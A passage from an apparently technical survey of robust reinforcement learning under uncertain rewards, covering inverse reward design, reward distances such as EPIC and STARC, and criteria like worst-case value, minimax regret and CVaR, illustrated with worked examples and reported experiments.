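Suppose the designer writes feature weights w̃, and let φ̃ be the expected feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. If the true weights are w*, the model gives w̃ a probability proportional to exp(β w*·φ̃), where β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the probability of each possible set of true weights after seeing w̃:

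P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the prior probability of w*, before seeing w̃, and Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for each reward, so the researchers approximated it.

In the main example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The deployment map contains lava but the designer's training map does not, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, so the robot remains uncertain about lava even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero.

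Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew sample weights from the posterior and chose the route with the best worst-case reward across the samples, which thus serve as an uncertainty set. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards written for several environments into one posterior, but maximises the expected reward under it, which is the same as planning with the average weights. If the prior for lava is symmetric around zero, lava's average weight is zero and the robot will take a short cut across it.

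In a harder test, the robot observed each square as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no feature for lava. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, with values of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. The robot that planned for the worst case entered lava less often than one that maximized the fitted reward directly. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted squares into the three known types, because it could label lava as a target.

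This shows how a set can cover something its designer never thought of. Lava had no feature of its own, but it changed the observations, so some possible weights penalised it. If lava had produced the same 50 numbers as dirt, no choice of weights could have given the two different rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method also needs a prior that covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They add that a robot planning this way will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava, and that their model does not allow for systematic mistakes by the designer.

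The researchers compared two ways of choosing the worst sample: once for the whole route, or separately at each step. Choosing at each step is more cautious, for the same reason that separate bounds are, but it worked substantially better. They suggest this is because they had few samples. When choosing at each step, one sample that penalises lava is enough to protect the robot at a lava square, whereas choosing once for the whole route requires a single sample that penalises every dangerous terrain.

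As the opening section showed, adding a constant to one utility can change the max-min choice, so it matters which outcome serves as the reference point. Options A, B and C from that section score 10, 7 and 4 under u1 and 0, 3 and 4 under u2. Suppose the designer measures every score relative to C:

| Option | u1 relative to C | u2 relative to C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 | −4 |
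| B | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The max-min choice is C, but measuring utility relative to A or B makes that option the choice. The reference option is chosen unless another option is better under every utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the average features of the training behaviour to zero. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps and expect the best reference point to vary.

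### How large the set should be

The same three options show how the size of the set affects the choice. On the original scale, let the deployment utility be (1 − t)u1 + t·u2, where t ranges from 0 to a limit τ. A then scores 10 − 10t, B scores 7 − 4t and C always scores 4. None of these scores rises with t, so each option's worst case is at t = τ.

| Limit τ | Max-min choice | Worst-case value | Score given up under u1 |
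|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A | 10 − 10τ | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | B | 7 − 4τ | 3 |
| Above 0.75 | C | 4 | 6 |

The last column shows how much of the score under the training utility the designer gives up for a better guarantee. This loss jumps at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, where two options tie. At τ = 0.51, choosing B instead of A lowers the score under u1 by 3 points and raises the guarantee only from 4.90 to 4.96. At τ = 0.74, the same choice also lowers the score by 3 points but raises the guarantee from 2.60 to 4.04. A designer who is unsure of τ should therefore compare the choices over a range of values.

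Preference comparisons can supply the limit on t. Someone who prefers B to C must have 7 − 4t ≥ 4, so t is at most 0.75. A preference for A over B lowers the limit to 0.5. But a preference for B over A only shows that t is at least 0.5, so the worst case is still t = 1 and the rule still chooses C. Evidence makes the choice less cautious only if it rules out the utilities that caused the caution.

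With a posterior over t, the designer could choose τ so that t is below τ with, say, 95% probability. The guarantee would then hold with that probability if the prior and the model of the evidence are right.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Most problems have no single number like t, so the designer needs another way to measure how far a reward is from the training reward. Numerical difference is a poor measure. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

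Another harmless change is potential-based shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Along any path, after discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the start state's potential remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's normalised return by the same amount, −(1 − γ) times the average potential at the start. The same holds if the designer adds shaping to a general utility, because the cancellation depends only on which occupancy measures are possible.

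Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn from fixed distributions. Any shaping in the first term cancels against shaping in the others. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for a reward and its negative.

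A small EPIC distance limits regret, the shortfall from the best policy. For normalised returns, the best policy for reward R₂ has a regret under R₁ of at most

16K × (size of R₁) × (EPIC distance).

K is large if either reward's best policy often makes transitions that are rare in the chosen distribution. With a uniform distribution over 32 states and 4 actions, K can reach 32² × 4 = 4,096, so even a small distance may give only a weak guarantee. EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate on such transitions because they fall outside the training data.

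When the transition probabilities are fixed, a designer can use them to compare rewards. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances that remove differences between rewards that average out over the possible next states, as well as any shaping, then rescale the rewards and compare them. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically.

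Suppose R₂ scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Moving from π₁ to π₂ can then reduce the return under R₁ by at most

U × (range of returns under R₁) × (STARC distance),

where U is a constant for the environment and the range is the gap between the best and worst policies. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least a fixed fraction of this bound. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range. EPIC does not guarantee this, because its bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same.

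Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates in continuous environments can be much less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four tested rewards in the expected order, but a designer could not have used them directly as a radius.

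One version of the STARC distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two standardised rewards. Under this version, the rewards within a given distance of the training reward form a cone, the same shape as the uncertainty set behind Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule. The cone contains rewards of every scale, and adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the distance, but worst-case values depend on both the scale and the constant. The designer therefore has to choose a scale and a zero, for example by setting the range of returns to 1 and the score of an existing policy to 0.

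The radius has to be based on evidence about the true reward. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so if a carefully built reward is within 0.1 of the truth and the training reward is within 0.2 of the careful one, the training reward is within 0.3 of the truth. When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data. Disagreement between the models means the radius needs to be large, but models that agree may share the same mistake.

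### When behaviour is the evidence

Designers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from what people do. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions follow from their preferences. Skalse (2025) explains in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and that no realistic behavioural model is entirely correct. The rewards that fit are a natural uncertainty set, but the set may exclude the true reward if the behavioural model is wrong.

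Skalse and Abate (2023) report in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that none of the three standard behavioural models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, so a designer may need to include in the set the rewards inferred under several values.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then proved that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Under any behavioural model in which actions change continuously with the reward, two rewards that are almost as far apart as possible in STARC distance can produce almost identical behaviour. The theorem assumes that the possible rewards include every reward of some fixed size.

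A designer cannot justify a small STARC ball around an inferred reward just by showing that the reward closely reproduces the observed behaviour. If one person slightly prefers the left path and another slightly prefers the right, both will choose almost at random. A small error in the data could then make either look like the other, although their preferences are opposite.

However, STARC distance does not measure how strongly people care. If the set keeps the rewards' original scale, mistaking one of these people for the other does little harm, because neither has much at stake. Rescaling every reward to the same range would turn a weak preference into a strong one and make the worst case look much more severe.

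### Removing redundant rewards

A ball usually contains many rewards that differ only by shaping. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this redundancy makes the adversary less effective. The adversary gains nothing by moving between equivalent rewards, but because it works from noisy estimates, it may drift among them instead of finding a worse reward. They propose projecting the set, which replaces each group of equivalent rewards with a single representative.

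The paper illustrates this with a two-state example. From s₁, actions a₁ and a₂ both lead to s₂, with rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so only r₁ − r₂ affects the ranking of policies. The projection can replace (r₁, r₂) with (r₁ − r₂, 0), which reduces the square of possible rewards to a line segment.

As drawn, however, this projection changes the max-min problem. In the square, the adversary can set both rewards to 0, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. On the line, r₁ − r₂ can be −1, so a policy that chooses a₁ with probability p has a worst-case value of −p, and the best policy always chooses a₂. The paper also shows a projection that centres the two rewards around zero. With that projection, the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2.

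The paper's theorem states that projection leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, provided the potential is zero at the start state. Under that condition, shaping can lower the rewards for leaving s₁ only if it adds a matching reward in s₂. If the process then stays in s₂, the two changes cancel and every worst-case value is preserved. But the projected rewards still depend on both r₁ and r₂, so the set no longer shrinks to a line. The set does shrink if rewards in s₂ are also uncertain, because it then contains equivalent rewards that satisfy the condition. In the neural network experiments, a small penalty pushes the potential at the start state toward zero but does not guarantee that it gets close.

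Liu and colleagues tested explicit max-min training in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must reach the opposite corner. The standard adversary kept using a significant share of each update for shaping. After projection, that share was close to zero, and the policy's worst-case return was substantially higher.

For larger tasks, they replaced the adversary with a bonus for random action choices or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, both of which correspond to particular uncertainty sets. With the bonus for randomness, projecting the reward raised the average score from 604 to 832 in the Atari game Seaquest and from 14.4 to 16.1 in Pong. Training with projection took roughly 10% to 25% longer.

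They also tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks where simulated bodies learn to move forward. During training, they imitated a faulty reward by adding a random amount to any reward that was zero or negative, which could reward moving backward. They then scored the policies with the original reward. The table shows results with the randomness bonus, where "faulty" means an average addition of 3, which the paper calls a shift radius of 3.

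| Task | Original reward, standard | Original reward, projected | Faulty reward, standard | Faulty reward, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 446 |

Projection helped in every row, but it did not always make the policy usable. On Walker2d, it raised the score from −260 to −188, but both scores are far below the roughly 3,000 that the same methods reached with the original reward. The gain was more useful on Hopper, where the projected version kept about 70% of its score and the standard version kept about 40%.

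The gains under the original reward suggest that projection also makes ordinary learning easier. On Walker2d with the faulty reward, the researchers added the removed shaping back in four equal steps, and the return fell from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260. This supports their claim that removing the shaping caused the improvement. But these larger experiments had no explicit adversary whose updates could be wasted, so the explanation that fits the MiniGrid results may not apply to them.

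Like shaping, multiplying a reward by a positive number creates redundancy, since it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a designer can't merge rewards that differ only in scale without changing the max-min problem, because their worst-case values differ.

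## Choosing the guarantee: worst-case value, regret or a risk measure

The same uncertainty set can lead to different policies, depending on what the designer wants to guarantee. The max-min formula guarantees a minimum score. A designer might instead want to limit how far the policy falls short of the best one, accept a small chance of a low score, or improve on a policy already in use.

### The criteria on one example

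Options A, B and C from the opening section score 10, 7 and 4 under u1 and 0, 3 and 4 under u2. Maximising the worst-case value means choosing C, which scores 4 under both.

Regret measures a missed opportunity:

regret(π, u) = (best score any policy gets under u) − (score of π under u).

The minimax regret policy has the smallest maximum regret across the set. In the example, the best scores are 10 under u1 and 4 under u2.

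| Option | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

B is the best single option, but randomising between A and B gives a lower worst-case regret. Choosing A with probability p and B otherwise gives a regret of 3 − 3p under u1 and 1 + 3p under u2. Both equal 2 at p = 1/3, where the expected scores are 8 under u1 and 2 under u2.

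Other criteria need probabilities. If the designer gives u2 a 10% chance, the expected scores of A, B and C are 9, 6.6 and 4, so a designer who maximises expected score picks A.

The percentile criterion, also known as value at risk, maximises the score that a policy reaches with a chosen probability. If that probability is 90%, the designer can ignore u2 and picks A, but at 95% the policy must reach the score under u2 as well, so the designer picks C.

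Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst cases, where the designer chooses what share of the probability counts as worst. At a share of 20%, the worst cases are half u2 and half u1, so A and B both average 5 and C averages 4. A has the highest CVaR for larger shares, B for shares between about 13% and 20%, and C for smaller ones.

Finally, the designer can maximise the smallest improvement over a baseline, such as the policy now in use. Suppose the baseline is a fourth option, D, which scores 5 under u1 and 1 under u2. Under u1 and u2 respectively, A improves on D by 5 and −1, B by 2 and 2, and C by −1 and 3. The designer chooses B because it guarantees an improvement of 2.

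| Criterion | Choice | Score under u1 | Score under u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | C | 4 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | A with probability 1/3, B with 2/3 | 8 | 2 |
| Expected score, 10% chance of u2 | A | 10 | 0 |
| Score reached with 90% probability | A | 10 | 0 |
| Score reached with 95% probability | C | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR over the worst 15% | B | 7 | 3 |
| Improvement over D | B | 7 | 3 |

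Worst-case value is the right criterion when the designer can name a minimum score that the policy must reach under every utility. Regret makes more sense when some utilities allow only low scores, because it doesn't penalize a policy for missing scores that no policy could reach. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend regret to elected decision-makers, who may have to justify their choices afterwards.

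A percentile suits someone who has to promise a result with a stated confidence. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out that such a guarantee lowers the chance of disappointing people after deployment and lets them gather more data or switch to another strategy. But a percentile ignores how bad the remaining cases are. At 90%, A would still be the choice if it scored −1,000 under u2. CVaR includes that score, so it is better when rare failures could be severe. Improvement over a baseline is the natural requirement when the existing policy is acceptable and the main concern is making things worse.

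### Zero points, scales and extra options

Suppose u2 comes from a survey that runs from −5 to 5, and the designer renumbers the scale to run from 0 to 10. This adds 5 to every u2 score and changes nobody's preferences. A, B and C now score 5, 8 and 9 under u2, and their worst-case values are 5, 7 and 4. The max-min choice moves from C to a mixture that picks A with probability 1/6 and B with probability 5/6, which scores 7.5 under both utilities.

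Regret and improvement over a baseline do not change, because the best score and the baseline's score under u2 also rise by 5. Every policy's expected score rises by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Percentiles and CVaR share the weakness of worst-case value unless the designer applies them to regret or improvement over a baseline.

A related problem arises when one utility gives every policy a low score. If a third utility is added under which A, B and C all score 0, every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the max-min rule ranks them equally. Regret under the new utility is 0 for every policy, so the minimax regret choice does not change.

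Regret still depends on scale. If the designer doubles the u2 scores instead of shifting them, regret under u2 doubles, and the probability of choosing A falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The designer therefore has to decide how many u2 points one u1 point is worth, but not where each scale starts.

Regret also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the designer finds a new option that scores −20 under u1 and 6 under u2. The best score under u2 rises from 4 to 6, which adds 2 to the regret of A, B and C under u2. This changes the minimax regret choice, which is now B alone, with a regret of 3. The max-min choice is still C.

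*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares criteria of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. A designer might reasonably want a rule whose choice stays the same when a constant is added to one of the utilities, and also when the rule is offered an extra option that it would not choose. Worst-case value fails the first requirement and regret fails the second. Expected score meets both, but only if the designer can supply probabilities.

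### Minimax regret when rewards are known only within ranges

With two utilities, regret is simple to calculate. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses regret to choose a policy when the designer knows only linear constraints on the rewards, such as an upper and lower bound on each. If the resulting policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any rewards that satisfy the constraints.

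If the set is a short list of reward functions, the problem is easy. The designer finds the best score under each one, then solves a linear program for the occupancy measure with the smallest maximum regret. The problem is harder if the set gives a range for each reward value, because the list becomes very long. For a given policy, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the set, where each value is at one of its bounds. With 50 reward values, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

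Regan and Boutilier add utilities to the list one at a time instead of listing them all at the start. On the example above, their method might start with u1 alone and pick A, which has no regret under u1. It then searches the whole set for the utility under which A has the most regret, finds u2 with a regret of 4, and adds it to the list. It next picks the mixture of A and B with a regret of 2. No utility in the set gives this mixture a higher regret, so the method stops.

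Finding the worst reward is the computationally demanding step. The adversary chooses both a reward and the best policy for that reward, and the formula for regret multiplies the two together. Working backwards one step at a time, as ordinary planning methods do, would make the adversary too powerful by letting it choose a different reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier instead use a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for every state-action pair. They could solve it exactly only for small problems, but an approximation ran much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

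Finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, so reformulating the problem is unlikely to remove this difficulty. Improvement over a baseline is much easier to compute because it compares the policy with one fixed policy. The adversary then chooses only a reward, and the problem has the same form as maximising worst-case value.

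### Using regret to choose the next question

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the person whose preferences matter. Each question has the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to judge rewards as numbers, so the questioner can instead offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

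Regan and Boutilier prefer to ask about the reward with the largest product of two quantities: the width of its range and the time that a policy spends at its state-action pair. They calculate this for both the current minimax regret policy and the adversary's best alternative. Suppose one reward has a range of 10 but neither policy spends more than 2% of its time there, while another has a range of 1 and the adversary's policy spends half its time there. The products are 0.2 and 0.5, so their rule selects the second reward, whereas a rule based only on the width of the range would select the first. If neither policy visits a state-action pair, a question about its reward cannot reduce the maximum regret.

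Both rules were tested on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. With the preferred rule, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of what the designer didn't know about the rewards did not affect which policy was best. Asking about the widest range first cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

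In a larger test, a system with 900 state-action pairs had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered roughly 12% of the pairs. When Regan and Boutilier used the max-min policy to choose the questions instead, the questions covered just over 68% of the pairs and the results were worse. On the random problems, after the early stages, regret-based questioning gave policies with better worst-case values than the methods that maximised worst-case value directly, because its questions narrowed the set of possible reward functions where it mattered.

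In these tests, the simulated person always answered correctly. One wrong answer can remove the true reward from the set, in which case the regret guarantee no longer applies (see the previous section). *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor) allows for noisy answers by estimating how much each one would improve the decision, but its method requires a numerical reward, which is harder to give than a yes or no.

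### Percentiles and CVaR over many possible rewards

*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) presents percentile criteria as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism. It finds that some forms can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

One efficient case is when the designer's uncertainty about the rewards follows a joint normal distribution, with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ. The score of an occupancy measure λ is then also normal, and the policy reaches

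r̄·λ − 1.645 √(λᵀΣλ)

with 95% probability. The square root is the standard deviation of the score. For example, a policy with a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 reaches only 3.4 with 95% probability, whereas one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 reaches 6.4.

This formula is also a worst-case value, the lowest score over an ellipsoid of rewards around the mean with a radius of 1.645 standard deviations. With 50 independent rewards, an ellipsoid that contains the true reward with 95% probability needs a radius of about 8.2. A designer who builds this 95% set and maximises the worst case over it therefore subtracts about 8.2 standard deviations from the mean score, when 1.645 would be enough for a 95% guarantee on the one policy that will be deployed. The larger radius is needed only for a guarantee that holds for every policy at once.

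The assumption of a normal distribution may be wrong, so *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) considers a set of distributions. If the set is defined by moments, such as the mean and covariance, the problem remains a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently. If it is defined by the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the problem has integer variables and is harder to solve.

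For an arbitrary list of possible rewards, optimising a percentile is NP-hard. With 100 equally likely rewards and a 90% target, the designer may ignore any ten of them, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which. CVaR avoids this choice by averaging over the worst cases instead of discarding them. For a policy's score X and a worst share q, it equals

max over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q,

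where σ is a threshold and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For option A with a worst share of 20%, the best threshold is 10, the average shortfall is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and CVaR is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5, as before. The shortfalls are piecewise linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this formula in a method called BROIL. It takes a sample of rewards from a posterior, which could come from demonstrations or from a hand-written reward, and maximises

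w × (expected score) + (1 − w) × CVaR.

The weight w ranges from 0, where only the worst cases count, to 1, where only the average counts. In the three-option example, with a 10% chance of u2 and CVaR over the worst 10%, the choice is C when w is below 0.28, B when w is between 0.28 and 0.56, and A when w is above 0.56. The score can be the policy's return or its improvement over a demonstrator.

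Brown and colleagues first tried the method on a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing costs little on average but carries a growing risk of a very large cost. They computed the policies from 2,000 sampled rewards. The policy for w = 1 never replaced parts. The policy for w = 0 always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate weights reduced expected return slightly and greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

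In another test, a demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares, leaving it unclear how bad the red squares were. With a low w, the route that counted as safe depended on the baseline. BROIL avoided red squares when scores were measured against the demonstrator, but with plain returns it took a short cut through one, because some of the sampled rewards also penalized white squares, which made a longer route riskier.

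An earlier max-min method also avoided red, but it was designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals so closely that it moved partly at random and did not always finish quickly. BROIL did better than this method both on average and in the worst 5% of cases. However, Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimises, so the test doesn't show how the policies perform when the posterior is wrong.

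Sampling the posterior was also slow because it required solving a planning problem many times. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) instead infers the posterior from preferences between demonstrations and trains the policy by gradient steps. It reports significant gains over other imitation learning methods when limited demonstrations leave the reward very uncertain.

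### Regret-based training against goal misgeneralisation

The largest experiments comparing expected value with regret concern uncertainty about environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward is correct everywhere and that the policy may face different levels, such as mazes with different layouts. In most training levels, the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour. In a small share, which the paper calls distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy can miss the intended goal. Most deployment levels are distinguishing levels.

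The paper's proof that ordinary training can fail requires distinguishing levels to be rare in training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up 1% of training. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that policy. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each, its average loss in deployment exceeds 0.72.

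Regret-based training rules this out in theory. The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, on every level. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and any policy within 0.01 of it has regret of at most 0.01 on each level and on any mixture of levels in deployment.

This argument applies only partly to uncertain utilities, because a policy usually cannot observe which utility applies. In the three-option example, no policy has a maximum regret below 2, and the minimax regret policy falls 2 points short of the best if u1 is correct. The paper's extension to levels that the policy cannot observe has the same limitation. The guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest possible maximum regret and the smallest regret possible in deployment.

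The researchers tested the theory in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze:

- Cheese in the corner: the goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.
- Cheese on a dish: the goal is again the cheese, and the proxy is to reach a dish that is usually in the same place.
- Keys and chests: the goal is to open chests, which uses up keys, and the proxy also values collecting keys. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in deployment.

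The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The ordinary method drew levels at random from this mixture. The regret-based methods kept a buffer of levels with high estimated regret and trained the policy on those. One of these methods, ACCEL, also made small edits to the stored levels. They estimated regret using either the best return the agent had achieved on a level or the true maximum return, which they computed with a graph algorithm.

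Policies from ordinary training pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training levels in the corner and chest tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner task. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were very rare, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

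Regret-based training failed when the adversary could not find distinguishing levels. When the training mixture had none and edits could not create any, the buffer never contained one. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even with 0% distinguishing levels in the mixture.

It also failed when the regret estimates were poor. In the chest task, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the best return achieved so far. Deployment-style levels have few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return on them by chance, and the estimated regret was low even on levels where it could have done much better. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that existing estimates miss challenging levels. Their replacement estimate did better,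 and when combined with a new way of generating levels, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

In the grid-world study, training against the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret produced policies that did badly even on ordinary levels. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. No policy can score on an unsolvable level, so the agent learned nothing from it. The max-min rule has the same problem with a utility under which every option scores 0. Using regret avoids the problem in both cases.

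### Is the worst case too cautious?

Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the worst reward makes policies avoid harmless things. In their example, a car that detects an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has little to lose by carrying on. A max-min rule would make the vacuum cleaner avoid the pattern too if the set of possible rewards included a disastrous one for crossing it.

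In the three-option example, C has the highest expected score only if the probability of u2 is above 75%, and A has the highest whenever it is below 50%. A designer who thinks u2 has a 10% chance and still chooses C gives up a lot of expected score for protection, and even a poor estimate of that probability would be enough to reject C.

Defenders of the max-min rule can reply that the designer may not have even a rough probability worth using. An estimate based on behaviour the designer has already examined may be too low, because training moves the policy towards states that the training utility overvalues.

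An error in the utility also affects every trip, so it doesn't average out over repeated use. If a robot's wheels slip on 10% of trips, the other 90% can make up for it. But if there is a 10% chance that u2 is what people want, a robot that always chooses A has a 10% chance of scoring 0 on every trip. Expected score treats these two risks alike. That is reasonable if the scores already reflect the harm of failing every time, but a designer who scores each trip separately may have left that harm out.

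A policy can be too cautious because of the set of utilities rather than the worst-case criterion, as when separate bounds led the delivery robot to take the road. A badly chosen zero point can have a similar effect. In these cases, tightening the set or measuring improvement over a sensible baseline may be better than giving up the worst-case guarantee.

Several criteria offer a compromise. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores, and called the weight on the best score the "coefficient of optimism". In the example, this picks C for coefficients below 0.25, B between 0.25 and 0.5, and A above 0.5. BROIL's weight has a similar role. Neither weight has an obvious correct value. CVaR can also be as cautious as the max-min rule. If u2 has a 10% chance, averaging over the worst 10% also picks C. Brown and colleagues warn that a car that considers only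 unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy motorway.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead ask the designer for partial information about probabilities. The designer supplies nested sets, each with a confidence level, and then maximises the expected score under the worst distribution consistent with them. Suppose the true utility is a mixture of u1 and u2, and the designer is at least 80% confident that the share of u2 is no more than 0.2. The worst distribution puts 80% of the probability on a share of 0.2 and the rest on u2 alone, for an average share of 0.36. A then has the highest expected score, 6.4. If the designer is only 50% confident, the average share rises to 0.6 and B has the highest expected score, 4.6.

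## Solving the problem when the utility is an expected reward

If every utility in the uncertainty set is an expected reward, maximising the worst-case value is often not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a designer can solve the problem exactly. In larger environments, the adversary's choice of utility often reduces to a penalty that ordinary training can include.

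### A linear program for a short list of rewards

Suppose the set contains K reward functions, r₁ to r_K. The unknowns are the occupancy measure λ and a number t, which stands for the guaranteed score. The designer maximises t subject to

t ≤ Σ rᵢ(s, a) λ(s, a) for every i from 1 to K,

where λ must also be non-negative and satisfy the flow equation from the opening section, so that some policy can achieve it. At the solution, t equals the lowest of the K scores. Every condition is linear in t and λ, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. With 32 states, 4 actions and 10 candidate rewards, it has 129 unknowns, 32 flow equations and 10 reward constraints. The policy then follows from λ.

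The set can also contain infinitely many rewards, such as all those that satisfy some upper and lower bounds or agree with a list of comparisons. For a fixed λ, finding the worst of these rewards is a linear program. Its dual is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, so the designer can merge it with the maximisation over λ. Grand-Clément shows that the same approach works for many sets with curved boundaries.

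Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a problem with uncertain transitions and constraints on the policy can have a different optimal value from its dual, so standard tools that assume the two values are equal can fail.

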